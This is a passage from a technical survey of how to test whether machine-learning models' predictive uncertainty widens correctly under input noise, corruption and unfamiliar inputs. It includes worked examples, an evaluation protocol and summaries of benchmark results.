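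According to *DeepUQ* (2024), a study of regression on tables and images, the predicted noise should grow with the injected noise and match its true size, for noise in the inputs as well as in the outputs. Matching the size is harder. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) build a network whose units switch at random between two activation functions. On a noisy sine wave, the spread of its predictions grew where the noise was stronger. But they train on the ordinary loss with one random pass at a time, which does not directly train the spread to match the noise, and the sine-wave plot shows only that the spread grows.

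Tests should also include data with little noise. *TSCoNet* (2026) tested a forecasting network on synthetic data, varying the noise over a thirtyfold range, and the network's raw intervals contained too few outcomes when the noise was low. The paper calls this an artefact of the low-noise setting, which may be right, but the intervals would still mislead someone who used them on clean data. A likely cause is that the network's own errors, which a learned noise variance tends to miss, make up more of the total error when the noise is small.

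Where possible, the comparison should use the exact distribution, because noisy labels are a weak check. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares a stochastic and a deterministic latent-state model on a task with four possible codes, where Bayes' theorem gives the exact probability of each. Both models picked a most probable code in practically every test case. The stochastic model's probabilities were much closer to the exact ones, with a divergence of 0.009 nats against 0.042 for the deterministic model. Equal probabilities for all codes would score 0.411. Yet the calibration error computed from 512 sampled labels was 0.063 for the stochastic model and 0.048 for the deterministic one, a difference well within sampling noise. With so few labels, split into ten bins of about 51 each, and an accuracy near one half, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.056.

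### Noise in the inputs during training

Suppose y = 2h, where h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor measures h with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 in both training and testing. Given a reading x, the best prediction of y is 1.6x rather than 2x, because part of the reading is noise, and the variance of y around that prediction is 0.8. Multiplying the noise variance by the squared slope, 2², gives 1 instead, because this calculation ignores the distribution of h. A tester who used 1 as the correct variance would wrongly judge a perfect model to be overconfident.

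To the model this is ordinary aleatoric uncertainty, and a good one learns the 0.8 from the data. Several studies have found the right trend here. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) added measurement noise of 2%, 4% and 6% to the inputs of a model of ageing insulation. The aleatoric part rose at each step and the epistemic part stayed comparatively stable. The paper takes this as a sign of proper calibration, but a rising curve can have entirely the wrong height. In *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023), an ensemble had to estimate the variance of the input noise:

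| True variance | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble's estimate | 0.88 | 1.59 | 5.57 | 11.68 | 32.35 |

The trend is right throughout, and the last estimate is four times too large.

If the noise level varies, a network needs to be trained on inputs with different noise levels. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) gave networks the size of the input noise as an extra input, trained them at one fixed level and tested them at others. Ensembles did best, but most networks stayed too confident on very noisy inputs. This is unsurprising, since a network can't learn how to respond to changes in an input that stays constant during training.

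Noise is a particular problem for neural processes, which learn from a set of observed points. If training rewards the model for reproducing those points as well as for predicting new ones, it learns to copy their errors. *Robust Neural Processes for Noisy Data* (2024) therefore rewards only the prediction of new points and adds a penalty on the predicted variance. The best weight for that penalty tended to rise with the noise level.

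### Corruption that appears only at test time

Suppose the model has learned the 1.6x and the 0.8 perfectly, and then the sensor changes. For these bell-shaped distributions, the results follow exactly:

| Sensor noise variance at test time | Typical error of the prediction | Predicted standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | Best achievable error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.89 | over 99.9% | 0 |
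| 0.25 (as in training) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 90% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.89 | 63% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 0.89 | 35% | 1.79 |

On a plot, an overconfident model's error climbs while its spread stays flat and its coverage falls. This happens even when training has gone as well as possible, and extra draws of z would not help. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, even for a forecaster who knows the new noise level, but a good model can widen its intervals as its error grows, so that coverage stays near 90%. Fitting the training data doesn't require this widening, so it has to come from the design of the model, from disagreement between several models, or from training on corrupted examples, which turns the problem back into the previous one.

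### A protocol

The following steps keep the cases apart.

1. Train and test on synthetic data with a known noise level, and compare the spread with the right answer.
2. Train the real model, fit any rescaling factor on clean held-out data, and freeze both.
3. Corrupt the test inputs at five or more rising severities, one type of corruption at a time, and leave the outcomes unchanged. Include the clean inputs as severity zero.
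4. At each severity, compute the error of the mean prediction, the total predicted standard deviation and the coverage of 90% intervals, with the same number of draws each time.
5. Plot all of them against severity, with the error and the standard deviation on the same axis.

All of the curves are needed, because a single score such as the CRPS can hide intervals of the wrong width. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) reports calibration and the narrowness of intervals separately for a similar reason. In a good model, the error and the standard deviation rise together and the coverage stays level. If the standard deviation rises above the error and coverage is close to 100%, the intervals are too wide. The most common problem is probably a standard deviation that rises more slowly than the error.

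Requiring only that uncertainty increase when inputs are corrupted is too weak a test, because a model whose spread grows by 1% while its error triples would pass. *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) states such a requirement as a "Corruption Principle" and checks on heart scans that added noise increases the uncertainty. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) plots the average uncertainty at seven noise levels and also compares it with the error. Its noise levels run from 0.01 to 0.5, and pixel values are clipped to between 0 and 1. At the highest levels the actual noise is therefore smaller than the stated level, since half of all draws leave a black pixel black.

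The severities should cover the point at which the model breaks. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) tested a standard network that outlines brain tumours, and measured the overlap with the true outline, where 1 is perfect. Under Gaussian noise at severities 1 to 5 the overlap was 0.988, 0.951, 0.323, 0.110 and 0.062, so a test that stopped at severity 2 would have found almost nothing. For a variant of this network, the entropy of the predictions was a usable warning at severity 3. A failed outline had higher entropy than a successful one 84% of the time, and under a contrast shift 99% of the time. The correlation between uncertainty and error under severe noise was 0.53, which means that uncertainty accounted for about 28% of the variance in error. (Software can supply the corruptions. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) describes a library with noise, blur, weather effects and compression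 artefacts at five severities.)

A narrow interval or a small prediction set can also mislead on its own. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tests conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of classes for each image, with a cut-off chosen on clean images so that the sets contain the true class at a guaranteed rate. The guarantee doesn't cover corrupted images. When contrast was reduced at severity 3, the sets contained the true class 60% of the time, and at severity 5 only 5%. The average set shrank from 1.30 classes to 0.32, which could be mistaken for growing confidence, but 76% of the images at severity 5 received an empty set because no class reached the cut-off. Counting the empty sets would alert a tester to the problem.

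### Calibration under rising corruption, 2019 to 2026

*Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard form of this test. The study applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities to two photo datasets. It also rotated handwritten digits, swapped topics in a text dataset and scrambled the categories in 37 million online advertising records. It measured calibration error, here the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

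Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as corruption increased, and good calibration on clean test data usually did not carry over to corrupted data. The clearest example was temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's outputs by one number fitted on held-out clean data. It worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images but fell behind dropout and ensembles as corruption grew. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities than no correction. The factor τ that repaired S-JEPA's spread is the same kind of correction, so there is good reason to check it on corrupted images before relying on it.

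Ensembles of separately trained networks did best almost everywhere, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a network did not help under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' gain did not come from size alone. Random weights in every layer worked best on the digits but were hard to train on large data sets. Adding randomness only to the last layer often gave worse results than a plain network. Ovadia and colleagues tested no model with a sampled latent variable.

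Recent tests on small networks gave the same ranking. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained image classifiers on ten classes and tested them at the highest corruption severity. Monte Carlo dropout's accuracy fell from 93.6% on clean images to 57.8% on corrupted ones, and its calibration error rose from 2.1% to 25.1%. A deep ensemble had about the same accuracy on the corrupted images, 57.5%, but a lower calibration error of 20.6%. The negative log-likelihood on these images was 2.05 for dropout and 1.68 for the ensemble. Assigning 10% to every class would score 2.30. Dropout did little better, although it was right more than half of the time, because it gave such high probabilities to its wrong answers.

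Disagreement between networks can reveal corruption that barely affects a single network's confidence. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) progressively corrupted 271 brain scans. The single network's confidence barely changed, while disagreement among three networks rose by 23% under the strongest brightness distortion and by 31% under the strongest blur. Disagreement was better at identifying degraded scans than at locating errors within them, and it became worse at locating errors as corruption increased.

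A full ensemble may not be necessary. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Suteu and Şerban (2026) build ensemble members that share one network and differ only in how strongly they weight its features. They report that calibration holds up under corruption, but that detection of wholly unfamiliar inputs is weaker. They attribute this to the members being able to disagree about how much to rely on a feature, but not about which features to learn.

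### A latent-variable model on simulated and real images

*A Variational Latent-Space Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Spectral Image Emulation* (Ben Azizi, Guilloteau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that includes sampling z. Its networks replace a slow simulator, using maps of physical quantities such as chlorophyll content to predict the image that a sensor would record in many narrow colour bands. An autoencoder first learns to compress such images into z and rebuild them. A mapping network then learns to predict a distribution for z from the physical quantities, as a prior network does.

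One version handles each pixel separately, and another, the spatial version, processes whole images. Both also have dropout in the decoder, so the spread can come from z, from dropout, or from both. For each setting, Ben Azizi and colleagues ran 50 random passes and built intervals from the mean and standard deviation. They did this for simulated images of vegetation and for ocean images from the Sentinel-3 satellite:

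| Coverage of 90% intervals | Simulated | Satellite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel-wise, z only | 83.3% | 22.6% |
| Pixel-wise, dropout only | 97.3% | 28.8% |
| Pixel-wise, both | 99.2% | 48.6% |
| Spatial, z only | 44.7% | 38.7% |
| Spatial, dropout only | 89.7% | 67.1% |
| Spatial, both | 92.6% | 69.9% |
| Deterministic network with dropout | 99.3% | 46.6% |

Sampling z alone gave intervals that were too narrow in every case. Dropout alone brought coverage closer to the 90% target in all cases but one. The exception was the pixel-wise model on simulated images, where dropout made the intervals too wide and its 97.3% coverage was slightly further from the target than the 83.3% from z. If the errors were normally distributed and every interval were too narrow by the same factor, 22.6% coverage would mean standard deviations about a sixth of the right size, and the spatial model's 69.9% coverage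 with both z sampling and dropout would mean a bit over 60% of the right size.

The way the mapping network was trained probably explains much of the weakness of z. The network draws z from its own proposal and minimises squared error plus a divergence, with no posterior network during this training. In a similar arrangement, Sohn and colleagues' random z did no better than a plain network. Squared error pushes the width of z towards zero, and only the divergence counteracts this. The divergence had a weight of at most 0.001 in the autoencoders, so the remaining width may reflect that weight more than the noise in the data.

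Ben Azizi and colleagues trained separate models on the two data sets, so the fall from 83.3% to 22.6% measures how much harder real images are than simulated ones, not how one model performs under corruption. The comparison between the two designs is also somewhat uneven. The satellite scores include pixels of land and cloud, which have no valid physical inputs. The spatial model trained on such pixels with the inputs set to zero, whereas the pixel-wise model never trained on them.

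Land and cloud probably don't explain all of the overconfidence. On water alone, the pixel-wise model had a typical error of 5.33, and normally distributed errors of that size would need intervals about 17.5 wide. With both sources of randomness, its intervals averaged 4.65. Ben Azizi and colleagues also blame sensor and atmospheric effects that the models leave out. The deterministic network had the smallest error on water, 4.20, but its intervals covered less than half of the outcomes on the full images, so ranking the models by accuracy did not reveal the overconfidence.

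### Latent uncertainty that ignores the image

When a model's uncertainty stays flat as its inputs are corrupted, the cause can be deeper than the training procedure. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, studied variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a distribution over a latent variable z and reconstruct the image from a sample of z. The width of that distribution represents the model's uncertainty about what the image contains.

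Probability theory implies that the distribution of the latent variable z inferred from an image should change with the image's contrast. At zero contrast the image carries no information, so the distribution should equal the prior. As contrast rises, its mean should move away from the prior, the means for different images should move apart, and its width should shrink. In standard autoencoders trained on photographs of natural scenes, the means behaved as predicted, but the width did not shrink with rising contrast or return to that of the prior as the image faded.

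Their remedy is one additional latent variable, a positive number s that multiplies the decoder's output, so that the predicted image is s·f(z) instead of f(z). For a linear decoder, with a prior variance of 1, they derive the variance of each dimension of z:

σⱼ² = 1 / (1 + s²vⱼ/σ²)

Here vⱼ measures how strongly dimension j affects the image, and σ² is the pixel noise. When vⱼ/σ² = 24, the variance is 0.04 for s = 1, 0.14 for s = 0.5, 0.81 for s = 0.1, and 1, the prior variance, for s = 0. A model without s gives a variance of 0.04 for every image. This is correct under the model's assumption that all images have equally strong signal, but that assumption is false for a faded image.

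Catoni and colleagues applied increasing blur and pixel noise to chest X-rays. The standard autoencoder's uncertainty stayed low and almost constant even when the image was no longer recognisable. With the extra variable s, uncertainty rose under both kinds of corruption. They also blended pairs of handwritten digits, which should be most ambiguous near the middle of the blend. Uncertainty peaked there for 44 of the 45 pairs with s and for 14 without it. Adding s increased training time by roughly 10%.

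Monte Carlo dropout did not correct the standard model's results on blended and unfamiliar images, and a training bound with several samples of z per image did not solve its problem with contrast. This supports the view that the model's assumptions about images are at fault, rather than the number of samples it uses.

The theory explains the blur result better than the noise result. In the linear case, s grows with the size of the part of the image that the decoder can represent. Blur shrinks that part, so s falls and the uncertainty rises. Random pixel noise would, if anything, enlarge it slightly, which should raise s a little and lower the uncertainty. In the trained networks the uncertainty rose instead, so the evidence that it increases with pixel noise is only experimental.

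These widths describe z, but a user needs the uncertainty of a prediction, so Catoni and colleagues trained digit classifiers on samples of z from each autoencoder. The version with s gave higher entropy on blended digits, and also on X-rays and scrambled images, which the classifier had never seen. Entropy should be higher for such inputs, but it can't show on its own that the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. That requires the coverage or calibration curve from the protocol.

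## Testing whether the spread widens on unfamiliar inputs

A clean, sharp input can still be unlike anything in the training data. If a network trained on city streets is given an image of a country road, its user would like the spread of its predictions to widen, but the usual training objective gives no reason to expect this.

### Why the spread extrapolates freely

Both terms of the CVAE's loss, the prediction error and the divergence, depend only on what the networks output at the training inputs. Two prior networks that agree at every training input therefore have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Fixing the prior doesn't help, because the decoder controls how much z affects the prediction, and the loss doesn't constrain the decoder away from the training inputs either.

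The spread on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the networks extrapolate. Many networks use piecewise-linear units, so their output continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. *Teaching Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning through Use Cases* (2021) sets students a small regression problem that shows this. The training inputs lie between −π and π, and the unfamiliar inputs lie between −2π and −π and between π and 2π.

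Suppose that the true curve is sin(x), and that the noise in the training data grows by a constant factor per unit of x, from a standard deviation of 0.1 at −π to 0.4 at π. A latent-variable model fits this perfectly. Its decoder outputs a curve plus z, and its prior network outputs the logarithm of the width of z, which is a straight line in x. Outside the interval both networks continue straight on:

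| Input | True mean | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2π | 0 | 3.14 | 0.05 | 63 |
| −π | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| π | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2π | 0 | −3.14 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The model is equally wrong at both ends, but its spread halves on the left and doubles on the right because it continues the trend in the noise inside the interval. With constant noise, the spread would have stayed flat.

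The spread is also unconstrained in real networks. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, found that a regression network with a learned variance settled at a constant, arbitrary spread outside the training data. The conditional flows of Sharma, Shetty and colleagues blend neighbouring training outcomes where they have underfitted, which widens the spread, but far from the data there are no neighbours to blend.

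The spread is more likely to widen on unfamiliar inputs when it is measured across separately trained networks, because each extrapolates differently. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) trains three flow models from different random starts and measures the spread of their average predictions. Like the epistemic part of the variance formula, this measure leaves out sampling noise. The models agree on valid inputs and disagree on invalid ones. Each query requires three runs of the sampler, which the paper considers prohibitive for real-time use.

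### Noticing and forecasting

The spread of a model's predictions can widen enough to flag an unfamiliar input without giving a sound distribution for it. Suppose three networks learn the sine curve equally well on an interval ending at π, then continue in straight lines with slopes of −0.9, −1 and −1.1. At 2π they predict −2.83, −3.14 and −3.46. The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.26, compared with practically zero inside the interval, so it flags the input reliably. But the true value is 0, so the error is about 3.14, twelve times the standard deviation.

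A network can also forecast well outside its training interval without its spread widening. If the noise is constant, a network that receives sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x forecasts as well at 2π as at 0, because both points give it the same inputs. Its predictive distribution is correct everywhere, and it cannot detect when x is outside the training interval.

A warning that an input is unfamiliar can also be correct but useless. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, every image is unfamiliar, but the colour doesn't affect whether the robot will hit something. A robot that stopped at every unfamiliar image would never move there.

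Researchers test whether a model detects unfamiliar inputs far more often than they test whether its predictive distribution is accurate on them, partly because many unfamiliar inputs have no correct answer. For example, neither label is correct when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a picture of a teapot. In regression, the true value often becomes known later, as with the temperature on a day of record heat, and researchers can then compute coverage the same way as on familiar inputs.

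### The detection protocol

The tester needs a set of familiar inputs held out from training, at least one set of unfamiliar inputs, and a score that should be higher for the unfamiliar ones. For a regression model, the score may be the predicted standard deviation. For a classifier, it may be the entropy of the predicted probabilities or the disagreement between ensemble members.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats the task as binary classification with two possible errors: flagging a familiar input and missing an unfamiliar one. The AUROC summarises both errors over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting one half. For example, if three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 3 and two unfamiliar ones score 2 and 4, the unfamiliar input scores higher in four of the six pairs and ties in one, so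 the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the spreads, so multiplying every spread by a thousand leaves it unchanged. The three networks above would score a perfect 1 if they agreed exactly inside the interval, even though their forecasts outside it are very poor.

The best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is their density divided by the density of the familiar ones. This ratio changes with the kind of unfamiliar input, so no single score can be best for every kind, and testers use several sets of unfamiliar inputs. "Near" sets resemble the training data and "far" sets do not. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests a simple way to build a set from a single collection of images by leaving some classes out of the training data and using them as the unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) adds two further groups: "extreme"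 sets, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on photographs, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a failing sensor.

### Traps in the protocol

Unfamiliar inputs that differ greatly from the training data can be so easy to detect that every method passes the test. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) compares eight detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. All eight scored above 0.999 when the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits. When the network was instead trained on the hundred classes of the related collection CIFAR-100, and the unfamiliar inputs came from CIFAR-10, the detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.76.

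One mistake in building a near set is to pick a class that resembles the others and label it unfamiliar, although the network saw it in training. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark, much worse than guessing, to this mistake. After retraining without the class, the same detector scored 0.911 on it. The paper's check for the mistake flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of data sets, and that pair is hard for other reasons. The usual practice of taking the unfamiliar images from a different collection therefore seems to avoid this mistake.

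A tester who chooses a detector's settings by their results on the test sets will overstate how well the detector works on new inputs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tried as many as 695 settings for a single method. On photographs of skin lesions with ink marks, one detector was better at detecting red ink than purple or black when it used most layers of the network, but some choices of layer removed the difference. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a fairer procedure, in which the tester selects the settings using random noise in place of the unfamiliar images. Noise is very different from the training data, though, so settings that do well on it may not suit unfamiliar images that are closer to that data.

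Average spreads can't replace an AUROC, because the two can rank uncertainty scores differently. *Not Just How Much, But Where* tested a hospital-mortality model trained on intensive-care patients by giving it data from newborns. The simplest uncertainty score, the summed variance of the class probabilities, was on average 1.71 times as high for newborns, the largest ratio of any score in the test. But its AUROC was 0.778, lower than the 0.802 of the mutual information, whose ratio was 1.61. A few very high values had raised the average, while most scores in the two groups overlapped.

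Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on uncertainty measure whether a model is unsure, which is different from whether the input is unfamiliar. A model should be uncertain about a blurred photograph that might be a cat or a dog, even though such an image is familiar, and it will confidently classify an unfamiliar animal that looks exactly like a cat. The paper finds that this mismatch remains with larger models, more training data, estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and training on examples of outliers.

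The AUROC also penalises a model for justified confidence. If a network classifies 90% of the images from a new camera correctly and gives each prediction a probability of 90%, its uncertainty is appropriate, but a detector that uses it will miss most of the images. A familiar image that the network misclassifies ought to have high uncertainty, but this lowers the detector's score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* therefore also reports separate AUROCs for familiar images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly. The overall AUROC is their weighted average. With 80% accuracy, a score of 0.9 for the correct images and 0.5 for the incorrect ones gives 0.82, which is a poor guide to either group.

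### The probly benchmark

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published the most useful recent comparison for judging whether sampling a latent variable helps. All of its models start from the same pretrained network, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Of the two near sets of unfamiliar images, SSB-hard contains classes that people and networks easily confuse with the training classes, and NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers checked one by one to make sure none contains an ImageNet object. The far sets are iNaturalist, with photographs of plants and animals, and Textures, with surfaces such as fabric and stone.

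The latent-variable model in the benchmark is HetNet, which is designed to model label noise that varies from image to image. An ordinary classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. HetNet instead predicts a bell-shaped distribution over the logits, with correlations between classes. It then draws 100 sets of logits from it and averages the resulting probabilities.

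Evidential models are a different attempt to get uncertainty from one network in a single pass. They output a distribution over class probabilities directly, without sampling. Credal methods describe uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, often built from the members of an ensemble. The AUROCs, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Near sets | Far sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
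| HetNet (sampled logits) | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Random-weight network | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior Network (evidential) | 0.547 | 0.564 |

HetNet came eighth of 24 entries on the near sets and joint eleventh on the far ones. It comfortably beat both evidential models, but it differed from the plain network by only +0.004 on the near sets and −0.001 on the far ones, much less than its variation between runs of about 0.01. The deep ensemble was barely better than HetNet on the near sets and clearly better on the far ones. Even temperature scaling, which fits one number after training, scored higher than HetNet, at 0.788 on the near sets and 0.803 on the far ones. On CIFAR-10, HetNet was again close to the plain network and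 behind the ensemble, with near and far scores of 0.871 and 0.906 for HetNet, 0.872 and 0.912 for the plain network, and 0.901 and 0.928 for the ensemble.

This result is expected under the extrapolation argument. HetNet learns the width of its logits from label noise in the training images, and nothing in training makes that width depend on how familiar an input is. Hofman and colleagues note that HetNet does not model epistemic uncertainty explicitly. However, HetNet adds its latent variable at the output and has no posterior network, so its ranking is only indirect evidence about how a CVAE would behave.

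There are two reasons to be careful with small gaps on this benchmark. First, scores vary widely within the "near" group. The ensemble scored 0.717 on SSB-hard but 0.849 on NINCO, higher than on either far set. Second, the ensemble's results depend on how disagreement is measured. The figures above use the entropy formula. With a measure based on whether the members choose the same class, the ensemble's average fell to about 0.72 on the near sets and 0.76 on the far ones, below the plain network. That measure is exactly zero whenever all members choose the same class, which they do for most images, familiar or not.

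### Earlier evidence for sampled latents

The case in favour comes from smaller experiments. Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, trained classifiers on photographs of clothing and set a threshold on predictive entropy so that 95% of familiar images passed. They then tested the classifiers on six unfamiliar collections of images, including spectrograms of speech. On average, the threshold rejected 34% of the unfamiliar images for a plain network and 52% for one that drew 100 samples of a latent variable computed from the image. Sampling helped, but the classifier still accepted about half of the unfamiliar images.

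Rejection rose to 61% when it was based on how far the sampled z lay from the values typical of each training class, and to 91% in a model that also learned to reconstruct its input images. Unlike the entropy, that distance contains information about where the training data lie. The training set also mattered. Even the plain network rejected 85% to 94% of the images in every unfamiliar set when trained on handwritten digits.

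Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2024) report a stronger result in *Enhancing out-of-distribution detection through stochastic embeddings in self-supervised learning*. An embedding is the list of numbers a network produces from an image. Their networks learn without labels, by training to produce similar embeddings for two altered versions of the same image. In the stochastic version, the network outputs a mean and a width for each number and draws the embedding at random from that distribution, which a divergence penalty pulls towards a standard normal. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six unfamiliar datasets.

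Their best score is the divergence between a new image's distribution and that of its K-th nearest training image. With a training method called VICReg, it reached an average AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.796 for the highest class probability of a classifier trained with labels and 0.769 for ordinary distances between deterministic embeddings.

This is a real gain, with several limits. With the other training method they tried, Barlow Twins, the same score reached 0.813, hardly above the 0.805 of the labelled classifier. The result of 0.858 came from adding the randomness early in the network, and adding it later gave only 0.785. The early version also cost accuracy on ImageNet, 45.1% against 49.0% for the deterministic network. On the two sets of photographs most like CIFAR-10, the labelled classifier was better, with 0.799 against 0.742 on one and 0.800 against 0.783 on the other. (The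 paper calls these two sets "far" and the handwritten digits "near", the reverse of common usage.)

The average predicted width alone scored 0.784, below the labelled classifier. The randomness helped by improving the comparison with stored training examples, so using only a latent-variable model's spread would not give the 0.858. Giakoumoglou and colleagues present S-JEPA's spread as a measure of how ambiguous the hidden part of an image is, and leave epistemic uncertainty to dropout and ensembles.

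### Training the variance where there are no data

If the loss does not constrain the network's uncertainty away from the data, one remedy is to add a term that does. Segonne and colleagues generate pseudo-inputs in regions where data are sparse and train the network to be uncertain there.

One regression model treats the precision, which is one divided by the noise variance, as a latent variable. A network outputs a distribution for the precision at each input, and a prior specifies that distribution when nothing is known. On real examples, the model trains on the usual variational bound. A pseudo-input has no outcome to fit, so only the divergence term remains, which pulls the predicted distribution towards the prior. The method makes pseudo-inputs by fitting a rough density to the training inputs, starting from real examples, and moving each one step by step towards lower density. Points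 just outside the data turn out to be enough, because the network then extrapolates the right width further out.

Training the mean first and the variance afterwards prevents the extra uncertainty from making the predictions worse. An earlier method that put priors on the predictions at noisy inputs did not protect the mean in this way. It was never the most accurate method in tests on 24 regression data sets, half of which had a gap in the middle of the training data.

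The results are mixed. On a toy curve with growing noise, the spread rose outside the training interval as intended, but the same model without pseudo-inputs failed to do this. The model had the best value of its own training bound on 21 of the 24 data sets. However, that comparison covers only close variants of the model, and the bound rewards agreement with the prior, which the pseudo-inputs enforce. On test log-likelihood, the model was best on 2 data sets, compared with 5 for the same model without pseudo-inputs and 11 for a random-weight network. Segonne and colleagues accept the lower test log-likelihood in exchange for safer estimates.

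They also applied the idea to the decoder variance of a variational autoencoder, placing pseudo-inputs in its latent space. Sampled images were closer to the originals on all three datasets, but the log-likelihood improved on one and fell on the other two. The method needs no separate density estimate for this model because the encoder already gives the locations of the training images in the latent space. For other models, the density estimate is the main weakness, since a poor one may put the pseudo-inputs in unhelpful places.

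Even with better densities, the designer still chooses the width far from the data. One illustration sets it to the largest noise in the training data. In the sine example, that choice would give 0.4 at both ends, which is far better than 0.05 on the left, but the error of 3.14 would still be almost eight standard deviations. The method widens the spread by design, without estimating how wrong the mean will be.

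### Projecting unfamiliar inputs back onto familiar ones

McAllister and colleagues change the predictor's input rather than the predictor. They train a variational autoencoder on the robot's training images. For each new image, the encoder gives a distribution over z, and the decoder turns several draws of z into images that resemble the training data. The collision predictor, which may itself have random weights or be an ensemble, makes predictions for each of these images, and the spread of those predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

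This handles the black ceiling well. The reconstructions all have familiar ceilings of various colours, and they all lead to the same prediction. Suppose the robot asks for help when the mean predicted time to collision minus β standard deviations falls below two seconds. If every draw gives five seconds, the spread is zero and the robot drives on. Now suppose the image contains an unfamiliar obstacle, and six draws in ten reconstruct it as open floor, with five seconds to a collision, while four reconstruct it as a familiar obstacle, with one second. The mean is 3.4 seconds and the standard deviation 1.96, so with β = 1 the result is 1.44 seconds and the robot stops and asks for help.

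In simulation, the method improved the trade-off between safety and autonomy both with new wall and floor textures, which the robot should ignore, and with traffic cones, which it should not. With the cones, the advantage appeared mainly when the robot drove by itself most of the time. A test on a real remote-controlled car used 29,138 short drives in a building it had never seen. The table gives the share of crashes averted at different levels of autonomy, assuming that a human who takes over always prevents the crash:

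| Crashes averted | 50% of time autonomous | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic network | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Deterministic, with projection | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
| Dropout | 82.0% | 74.9% | 56.8% |
| Dropout, with projection | 88.9% | 79.1% | 56.6% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble, with projection | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

Projection helped every predictor by one to seven points at 50% and 70% autonomy, but helped none noticeably at 90%. The ensemble did better without projection than either of the other predictors did with it. Stopping whenever the autoencoder's density-based score indicated an improbable image averted only 24% of crashes at 50% autonomy, which is probably worse than stopping at random.

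The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images share the same underlying factors, such as the position of the walls and obstacles. If they don't, an unfamiliar image may have no sensible familiar counterpart. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a foreign traffic sign that means stop but resembles a familiar one that means go, which is why they sample many reconstructions instead of relying on a single best guess. But sampling only helps if the samples differ. If every sample turned a cone into open floor, the spread would be small and the robot would drive into the cone. The encoder determines how much the samples differ, and it is an ordinary network trained on familiar images, so its outputs on unfamiliar ones are as unconstrained as the predictor's.

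## Using the model's density of the input as a warning

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on inputs gives every new input a probability density, the p(x|D) that Aldomà and colleagues want alongside the predictive distribution. If the density is low, the training data contained little like this input, and the system can raise an alarm before it predicts anything. Bishop proposed such a check in 1994. It did badly on McAllister and colleagues' robot, which used a VAE to rebuild images, and later work on images gives general reasons for such failures.

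### Estimating the likelihood by sampling z

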